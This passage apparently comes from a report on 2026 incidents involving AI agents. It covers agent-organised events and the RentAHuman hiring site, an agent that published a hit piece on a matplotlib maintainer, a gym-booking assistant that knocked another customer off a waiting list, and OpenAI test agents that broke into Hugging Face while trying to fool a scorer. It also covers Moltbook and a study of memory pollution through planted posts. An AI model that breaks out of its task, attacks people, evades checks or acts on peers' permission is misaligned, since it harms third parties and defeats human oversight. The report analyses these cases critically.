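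The press played a much larger part here than in San Francisco. Gaskell approached reporters about two weeks beforehand and one of them came. Without the resulting article, a meetup of 50 people would have interested few people outside Manchester. The event closely fits Boorstin's description of a staged event, including the ambiguity about what had really happened. Sceptical coverage also publicised it. The Guardian reporter doubted Gaskell's independence, and Semafor called the correspondence "clunky" and at times "reckless", but both stories were about an AI that organised a party.

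Neither gathering shows whether an agent could draw a crowd for a cause. The guests knew that an AI was the host, and many presumably came for the novelty, which wears off. In Houston, people came because of a dispute they already cared about and had no idea who had called them there. Carrigan regards such events as novelty projects for now but suspects that people will begin to use agents for serious ones.

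### Agents that pay people

An agent that can't attract people to an event might try to hire them. Jack Clark had asked about agents that post paid tasks for people, and in February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo put the idea into practice by launching a site called RentAHuman. People create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. An operator can connect an agent to the site through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The agent can then search the profiles, post a task with a price and choose a worker.

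RentAHuman says it holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the client approves it. A person can do all of this in a web browser without an agent, and heise online's *Rent a human* noted early on that people were writing some of the requests themselves.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving, carrying things and meeting others face to face, and could therefore commit physical crimes through them. This is plausible, but the evidence that agents have often hired people for physical tasks is weaker.

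*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the first appeared. According to the site's records, 99 of them (32.7%) came through the API or the Model Context Protocol. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and some listings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own machine. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but much weaker evidence that a model decided what to post, because a person can write a script that does the same thing, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge. They also think 32.7% is a minimum, since a program can operate a web browser and look like a person.

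A few listings do look like the work of agents. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another asked for a designer to model a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." A Semafor item about the site mentions an agent helping to run a convention that apparently noticed for itself that beer was running low and paid a human to deliver more. Of these cases, that is the closest to event organising.

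Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings that asked people to open email accounts in bulk, impersonate someone in job interviews, and follow social media accounts for $1 a time, with up to 500 places available. Hired followers are real people with real accounts, so a platform that looks for automated behaviour would have trouble spotting them. The clearest cases of misuse involved human operators using the site's automation, and the researchers saw only suggestive signs of agents acting beyond what their operators wanted.

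Very little of the advertised work seems to have happened. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since a single listing can seek hundreds of workers. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share of places filled at 0.8%, although their total of 295 filled places would make it about 2.4%. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. One of the two researchers also applied for a social media job, followed the account as instructed and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

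### How much of RentAHuman was publicity

Some newspapers probably counted each place as a separate job in their early coverage. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. At the time, the site's homepage showed a total of 12,049 tasks, the same as the number of places in the 303 listings.

RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but this number may also be misleading. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. According to the post, the researcher Christopher Helm found the site's data unprotected in February and downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every one recorded zero bookings. This account is second-hand and the post ends by promoting the company's own products, but it is consistent with the figures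 from Mehta and Deshkumar. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) adds that only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to receive money. It also reports that one of the "real companies" Liteplo cited as a customer was his own employer.

Die Zeit also traced Memeothy, the best-known account said to be an AI agent that hires people. Three people who had publicly said that it hired them told the newspaper that they had contacted it first, through private messages on X. Its replies to the journalists took more than a week, which suggests that a person was writing them and that there may have been no agent.

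Some of the tasks were advertisements. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that in the first days an account called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The article judged the whole platform to be probably a gimmick. A photograph of someone with such a sign would suit a news story well, and the founders valued the coverage. In his profile on the *RentAHuman* page of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims he "broke the internet" and lists the magazines that featured him. The company's homepage shows the number of "featured publications" next to the number of profiles in its headline statistics.

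By the autumn people were certainly doing some jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes one that the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler placed to try out the site. In October, someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. In Porto someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason. In a study that Pérez Colomé cites, the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled "human", 72 named an agent or bot, and 31 said "other". Nobody can verify the labels from the public data. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

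There is no evidence yet that an agent has hired a crowd, but the price would not prevent it. At the Budapest rate, hiring a dozen people, about as many as joined the Heart of Texas rally, to hold signs for two hours would cost $840. RentAHuman already sells sign campaigns on busy street corners to anyone. Hired sign-holders might be enough for a photograph, but they would lack the local ties that brought out the larger crowd in Houston.

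The workers might not know who they were working for, either. In February the site labelled all 99 listings submitted through software as posted by a "human". JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agent usually acts for a company or a developer, and that no legal system recognises the agent as a person. A worker who was hurt, cheated or drawn into a crime would have to find the human behind the listing with very little information.

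## Which news events have agents caused without being asked?

Somebody wanted the parties in San Francisco and Manchester to happen and hoped people would hear about them. In three other stories of 2026, an operator gave agents an ordinary task or a test, and the way they did it made news that the operator hadn't sought. In February an agent attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation after he rejected its code. In August Australians learned of an assistant that had pushed a stranger off a gym's waiting list. The largest case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. It has since led to a lawsuit by the state of California and inquiries by the European Commission.

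### A rejected piece of code

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, had described a small speed improvement on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes, and had deliberately left it as an exercise for beginners. In February an account called crabby-rathbun submitted the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the case at the time, pointed out that the account's profile was full of signs of an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had published accusing him of prejudice.

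Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the account of the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, to set its own reminders, and to keep a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before it was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

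The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file doesn't mention retaliation. The operator claims not to know when the line about standing down was added, and the agent may have added it, since OpenClaw agents can rewrite such files.

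Shambaugh, the target of the post, gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published it without anyone's order or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He has good evidence against a pretender. The code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts, which included research and factual mistakes, followed each other too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. But this shows only that software produced the text. The evidence on whether somebody asked for it is mostly the word of an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their part, so his 75% is a guess, though a sensible one.

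Even by the operator's own account, the operator had encouraged the agent by asking it to write a blog, reply without consulting them, and be combative. The agent added only the attack on a named person.

The post did not get the code accepted, but it drew attention well beyond programmers. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone. Shambaugh estimated in an earlier post that a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, used the story to ask what the profession's own volunteers would do if agents began submitting articles or sitting exams. There were few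 formal consequences. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

### A place in the gym class

The gym case also involved OpenClaw. The user, whom the broadcaster ABC News called Andrew, had found booking his morning classes a chore, and his assistant used a flaw in the booking software to get round the gym's limits. ABC's report, which Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes at length, says that removing the other customer was something the assistant "was not asked to do". But according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Andrew had then asked whether the assistant could move him up the list, and it did so by taking out someone ahead of him. A reader who didn't know about that request might think the agent had also come up with the queue-jumping.

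ABC's story appeared on 10 August. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice pointing out that the agent had been unable to reverse the removal and linking the case to its existing guidance on agents (ASD, 2026). The incident gave the agency a memorable example of a risk it had already warned about. On the same day Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) combined the gym booking and the Hugging Face break-in in a single story about "rogue" agents. A month earlier, one lost place on a waiting list would probably not have interested a national security agency or an American news site.

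### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off some of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do.

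The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that from 8 July about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which escalated on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out.

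ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be beaten through the intended weakness, so many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that a scoring program would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They began searching Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had software sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer.

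OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents broke into another company even though they could have passed with the flags they already had.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read it. Many agents recorded that the attack lay outside their task, and a few stayed out of it. More often the reasoning ended like this: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused over doing harm outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents were taking permission from each other, much as the agents in San Francisco had accepted each other's inventions as facts.

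The investigators' account of these motives may be unreliable. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had shut off access to it. OpenAI also set the dates that the inquiry covered, though METR reports that, apart from removals marked in the text, the company cut nothing important to the conclusions.

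### What followed, and what was coming anyway

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, its staff connected the two events the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, and by the next day executives at other firms were demanding details. Two weeks later, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to the company in the millions.

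Other disclosures followed. On 31 July Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, some of them aimed at real people and organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted others to check their records, though the dates alone don't prove it.

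Within two weeks, 15 American state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve its records, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General slightly misstated the facts, announcing that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had kept for internal use.

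California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let agents enter other people's systems, in breach of the state's unfair competition law. The state also claims that such testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. It is seeking $2,500 for each violation, a small sum for OpenAI. It also wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on the case.

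*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the European Commission was already talking to both companies. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. In late August it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October it sent a narrower request to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, about the break-ins and any effect on European organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's official position was that it was still assessing the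 companies' replies, and this had not changed two days later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The law is unclear here because the act exempts research. In *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the act covers a company's internal tests at all. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its test and operates in the real world.

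The agents caused only part of this. Lawmakers had set the August date for the Commission's new powers well before the incidents. In May, IAPP reported, a Commission spokesperson was already promising to use those powers, if necessary, to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried European officials. The Commission was also adding 38 people to its AI Office by the end of July, which would have taken more than ten days to plan. It would probably have written to AI companies that autumn in any case. But the incidents prompted its questions about break-ins and its plan to proceed against two named firms.

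California's lawsuit is a more mixed case. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so the company had many opponents in state government. But those suits concern what a chatbot tells people. To claim that OpenAI's laboratory endangers its neighbours, Bonta needed an event like the hack, and he built his case around it.

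The effect on OpenAI's own practice is the easiest to trace. OpenAI had invested heavily in software that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for every test and training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It attributes the tighter safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so some of them would presumably have come later anyway.

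### From misconduct to public response

The three stories went through the same stages. An agent did something its operator had not expected, somebody found out, somebody made it public, reporters covered it, and institutions responded. The stages took very different amounts of time. Shambaugh found out at once, because the agent sent him the link. OpenAI had its first hints in late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what those hints meant. After the break-in, discovery and disclosure together took about ten days.

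Most misconduct probably never gets past the second stage. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the public knows of very few of those cases. The company reported the cases itself, and not all of them were attacks. Still, one involved non-public data on Australian government websites in June, two months before a gym booking made headlines as the country's first known autonomous cyber-attack. Publicity depends heavily on who the victim is. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and Shambaugh had a blog and good reason to write about what had happened. When agents misbehave only on a company's own computers, the company can decide whether to tell anyone.

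Agents can cause news events without having any interest in the public. The agents in ExploitGym were focused on a scoring program, and METR found that they seldom reasoned about hiding from people, although they often tried to get past automatic checks. One of the few times they discussed writing to a real person, to ask politely for access to some data, another agent vetoed the email as manipulation. Yet their break-in changed how a leading AI company runs its tests and set off official action on two continents. Unlike a campaign, it didn't have to get an audience to believe a message, because people drew their own conclusions about what such systems could do.

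These stories are newsworthy partly because nobody ordered the agents to act. If Andrew had removed the other customer himself, or OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face, the news would have been about a rude gym member or a corporate crime. In Boorstin's terms, these events are more like the train wreck than the interview, because nobody planned them in order to have them reported. Shambaugh's case is a partial exception, because the agent wrote for an audience, to shame one maintainer into changing his mind. But its actual influence, on how programmers and even actuaries think about agents, had nothing to do with that purpose.

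### Negligence or initiative?

Bonta objects to describing the attack as the AI's own initiative. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said that "narratives" about the attack have brought to mind science fiction about rogue AI, but that it was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. On this view, that description excuses people who were careless.

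A lot of evidence supports him. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own technical report, admits missing several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, so the danger a model poses depends heavily on how people set it up. Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. In Andrew's case, the gym's software had a flaw, and he had asked to jump the queue.

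Bonta has a reason to stress foresight, because it is easier to hold a defendant liable for foreseeable harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" in the suit. OpenAI's account is just as convenient for OpenAI. The company calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the world, and its spokesperson complained that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

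Negligence explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not what they did. Somebody at OpenAI could have predicted that models under this kind of pressure would cheat, and might have predicted that they would get out. Nobody there picked Hugging Face, divided the work among 700 agents or decided that a scoring program was worth breaking the law for. It is also hard to put everything down to one company's culture, because the British institute had similar trouble in its tests with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had failed to contain the models too, so it would be fair to call the whole field careless, but the models still contribute a tendency that shows up whenever careful people slip. The law is concerned with the human side, because only people and companies can be sued, but judging what agents will do next requires looking at the models' tendencies as well.

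The objection is strongest against the matplotlib story, where it may be correct. Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters little for the rest of us, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace, whoever orders them. He's right about the danger to people in his position. But if the possibility he puts at 20% is true, the most famous case of an agent attacking a person was really a person using an agent to hide their own role. The operator's messages to the agent during those 59 hours would show whether that happened, but Shambaugh never got to see them.

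## What happens when AI agents mostly talk to one another?

Shambaugh never found out how much of the attack on him came from the agent and how much from its operator. The same uncertainty applies to millions of posts on Moltbook. Matt Schlicht, head of the company Octane AI, opened the site on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents would post and people would only watch. It made world news within days because the agents appeared to have founded a religion and begun plotting against their operators. Most of the evidence researchers have since gathered suggests that people were behind the famous posts and that the agents seldom held conversations.

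### How an agent took part

Moltbook works like Reddit. An agent posts in a "submolt", a community devoted to one topic. Other agents vote the post up or down, comment on it, or reply to comments, and an agent earns "karma" when others approve. As the blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, posts go through an API, which is easy for a program and awkward for a person. The site has no button for posting.

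Once an agent had installed Moltbook's instruction file, a checklist it ran every half hour brought it back to the site without further work by the operator. But the operator could give it as much or as little direction as they liked, from telling it to post about anything to supplying the exact text. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander searched Twitter for people who had disclosed their prompts and found only four examples, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy".

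*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on how operators steer their agents. It draws on interviews with 11 operators and a survey of 53, of whom 50 had changed their agent's setup. About two-thirds did so at least weekly. One man used his agent to promote his professional platform and said he hardly cared what it posted as long as it gained karma. Another avoided giving his agent any narrow task, talked with it at length about books that had influenced him, and waited to see what it would do. When asked about the arrangement, the first man's agent replied that "the strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", which fairly describes the second degree of autonomy. The survey covered only operators of agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, so the typical operator probably did less steering.

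### A religion, a private language and threats

The religion was Crustafarianism, a faith built on lobster jokes. An agent called Memeothy was its First Prophet, and the first 64 agents to join became prophets who could add verses to its scripture. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, lists tenets including "memory is sacred" and "the heartbeat is prayer". The heartbeat is OpenClaw's regular check for things to do. Memeothy's operator said the agent had started the religion "while I slept".

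Other posts proposed a private language or encrypted messages that people could not read, and some declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, was almost as impressed, though TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that he soon changed his mind and called it "a dumpster fire".

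Few of the agents' posts were threatening. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts from the site's first days (Li, 2026). When Astral Codex Ten first looked, the most popular post was an account of a routine coding job. The campaign for secret messaging was also more mundane than it sounded, since its leading advocate, an agent called Eudaemon_0, was recommending an app that its own operator had written.

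### Who was posting?

Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million registered agents. At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that the site's code gave every visitor a key with unrestricted access to its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. That average is misleading because a few people registered agents in bulk. Afisha Daily reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had created 500,000 accounts with one OpenClaw agent, which would be a third of the total.

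The flaw also let anyone with the key read any agent's credentials, post under its name or edit existing posts, and Wiz changed one post to prove it. Schlicht's team closed the last hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans all date from 28 to 30 January, before the fix. A screenshot from those days is therefore poor proof that an agent wrote the post, though this doesn't mean an intruder did.

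People could also fool readers without the flaw. Someone opened an account in the name of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and later admitted using an "exploit" to get the real Grok's X account to verify it. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

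Wiz's conclusion that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" is true, but one person can own 88 agents and write none of their posts. CNBC, as TechRadar summarises it, reported that each post seemed to follow from explicit human direction, which seems too strong. Alexander pointed out that comments arrived too fast for people to have written them all. He also sent his own agent to the site, and it produced much the same sort of comments as the rest.

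Li tried to measure the human share of activity from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post now will disturb the pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account that always posts every four hours scores 0, and higher scores mean less regular posting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li labelled autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li labelled human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

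The score can mislead because an agent doesn't post every time it checks the site. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its checks, its score is the square root of 1 − *p*, so an agent that posts on one check in ten scores about 0.95 with no human involved. The score can easily pass 1 if the operator also switches the computer off at night. Conversely, a person who schedules an advertisement every six hours looks autonomous by this measure. Li found no link between the timing labels and either the content of the posts or the profiles of the operators.

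Li relies instead on what happened after the breach, when the site shut for 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing. But every operator had to reconnect their agent by hand, so these were mostly accounts whose operators were paying attention. Li also reports a much higher share of regular posters in the days after the restart than before, and explains that timer-driven agents needed no manual work to resume. That can't be true if every operator had to reconnect by hand. The 54.8% is best treated as a rough guess, and is probably too high.

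Tracing particular stories gives more convincing evidence. Li looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral. Three came from irregular accounts, and none came from a clearly regular one. The habit of writing about "my human" came from a suggestion in Moltbook's own instruction file. After the restart, anti-human content fell to a seventh of its earlier share. Crustafarianism's prophet also has the same name as an agent that supposedly hired people. Die Zeit investigated that case, and the hirer may not have been an agent at all. This doesn't prove that a person invented the religion, but there is little evidence beyond its operator's word that an agent did.

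### Did the agents answer each other?

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made up to 6 October. Only about 185,000 agents, or about 12% of registered accounts, had ever posted or commented. Overall, the traffic resembles that of human users. A few posts get most of the comments, and interest fades at the rate earlier researchers found on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post drawing new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old one.

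Votes were even more concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top tenth of posts took 96.64% of all upvotes, a larger share than in human social systems. Some of these votes were fraudulent, though. Shellraiser, an agent linked to a cryptocurrency, declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, far more than the number of agents that could vote.

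De Marzo and colleagues also found that a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but about six times as many on Moltbook. Fraud doesn't easily explain the difference, which remained after they checked for downvotes, the poster's standing and contentious subjects. They don't know what causes it.

The agents resemble people in other ways, but not in how they converse. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three, regardless of the number of comments. As a discussion grew, more agents answered the original post, but their exchanges with each other didn't get longer. Li found that about 1% of the links between agents ran both ways, meaning that each had commented on the other's posts, against 20 to 30% in typical human networks. Li's sample covers two weeks in which four accounts, apparently run together,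 wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. But threads were also shallow in De Marzo and colleagues' eight months of data, so the spam can't fully explain why agents' conversations are so short.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) likens the site to a "broadcast-oriented forum or blog aggregator" and suggests that its agents lack lasting memory and relationships more than language skills. Jack Clark's shared scratchpad scenario needs agents that take in what others have written. Agents that each answer the top post and move on could do that without ever having a conversation, though whether Moltbook's agents did take in each other's posts is a separate question.

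### Did shared norms form?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents over the first month and found that they responded strongly to upvotes, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Lai and colleagues, however, cite early work in which the population as a whole did not settle into shared norms. Both findings can be true if norms form within communities but not across the whole population. But a community can also look uniform without its members having changed their behavior. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which draws on 3.1 million posts from the site's first 100 days, attributes the distinct language of Moltbook's communities to attraction, meaning that agents that already write in a certain way gather in the same place.

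To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow the same agents over time. Lai and colleagues did this for agents that posted regularly. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between posts. Identical texts are 0 apart, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Within a single week, a Reddit user's posts were 0.79 apart on average, while an agent's were 0.49 apart.

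Over their first four weeks, the agents' own range narrowed by about 0.013 a week, while they moved closer to other agents by only 0.0024 a week. When Lai and colleagues compared older agents with newer ones in the same week, the movement toward other agents was too small to tell from zero. They call this pattern "semantic collapse", which seems a strong term, since the agents mostly repeated themselves more and became only slightly more alike.

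There are faint signs that agents influence one another. In communities with more unusual agents in a given week, everyone else's posts were more varied, by about 1.2% across the usual range, though some outside topic could have caused both. Of the operators who answered the question, 68% said that other agents' reactions had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal, but this is the impression of people who like to watch their agents develop. In laboratory games, small groups of agents can settle on a shared convention. It is hard to find the same thing on Moltbook, which had newcomers, spammers and operators rewriting instructions.

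### Did anything leave the site?

Alexander proposed judging Moltbook by whether its posts had real causes and real effects, which avoids the question of whether agents mean what they post. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, is it working on one, and would it choose something else if it could? If a religion on the site forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do its followers stop using them in their ordinary work for their operators? An agent could pass this test even if it were playing a part, because acting out a role can have real effects.

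Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". Most projects died within hours of their announcement. One agent thanked another for a tip that it said had ended weeks of debate about software design, but the story was made up, since agents don't debate design for weeks. An agent proposed a strike on 1 March, when agents would switch to open-weight models for a day, and two others offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would change his mind. It would have been a poor test, since few outsiders could tell that an agent had switched models for a day.

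Alexander did find a few small effects. At least one agent appeared to have earned a dollar in cryptocurrency from another by reviewing a product. An Indonesian man reported that his agent had met another Indonesian's agent on the site and introduced the two owners. The agent Eudaemon_0 learned a distinction from Islamic thought, between sincerity and showing off, from an agent whose main job was to remind a family to pray, and then kept bringing it up everywhere. Alexander guessed that Eudaemon_0's messaging app kept the idea permanently in its prompt, which would probably explain the repetition.

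Some of the effects were harmful. Agents had sent each other working credentials for OpenAI accounts in private messages, and the flaw that let Wiz read those messages exposed them to everybody. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a subtler risk. An OpenClaw agent does its background reading in the same session in which it works for its operator. In the experiments, run on a private copy of Moltbook, an agent read planted posts during a background check and then received a task from its user. In a second version, the agent saved its notes in the ordinary way before receiving the task in a new session. The paper concludes that material from the site can get into an agent's memory without the user noticing. Effects of the kind Alexander was looking for are therefore possible, at least when researchers plant the posts.

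The route through training data that Clark described may also be possible. *The Moltbook Files* warns that companies collecting text from the web often don't record where it came from, though Alexander expected AI companies to think hard before training on the site's posts.

The largest effects came through human readers and did not depend on any agent being persuaded of anything. Li reports that a cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the excitement, and Meta bought the site.

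### After the first weeks

Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined its Superintelligence Labs. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, the company praised the founders' way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory" and did not mention religions or plots. Days later, the site changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

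By then, agents were leaving the site. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined daily.

Alexander had thought the site might become more real with time. He blamed its abandoned projects on the limits of the agents, which could manage about as much work as a person does in four hours, and he noted that this limit was doubling about every five months. Later data show little sign of such a change, since posts from each month between February and August went quiet on almost the same schedule. This doesn't refute him, because the decline reflects operators' interest in sending agents to Moltbook as much as the agents' ability.

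### Personas that spread through people

Agents on Moltbook could read each other directly. In 2025 people described a slower route, in which users carry a chatbot's persona from one conversation to another. The Sydney persona had already spread in a similar way, through published conversations that ended up in training data.

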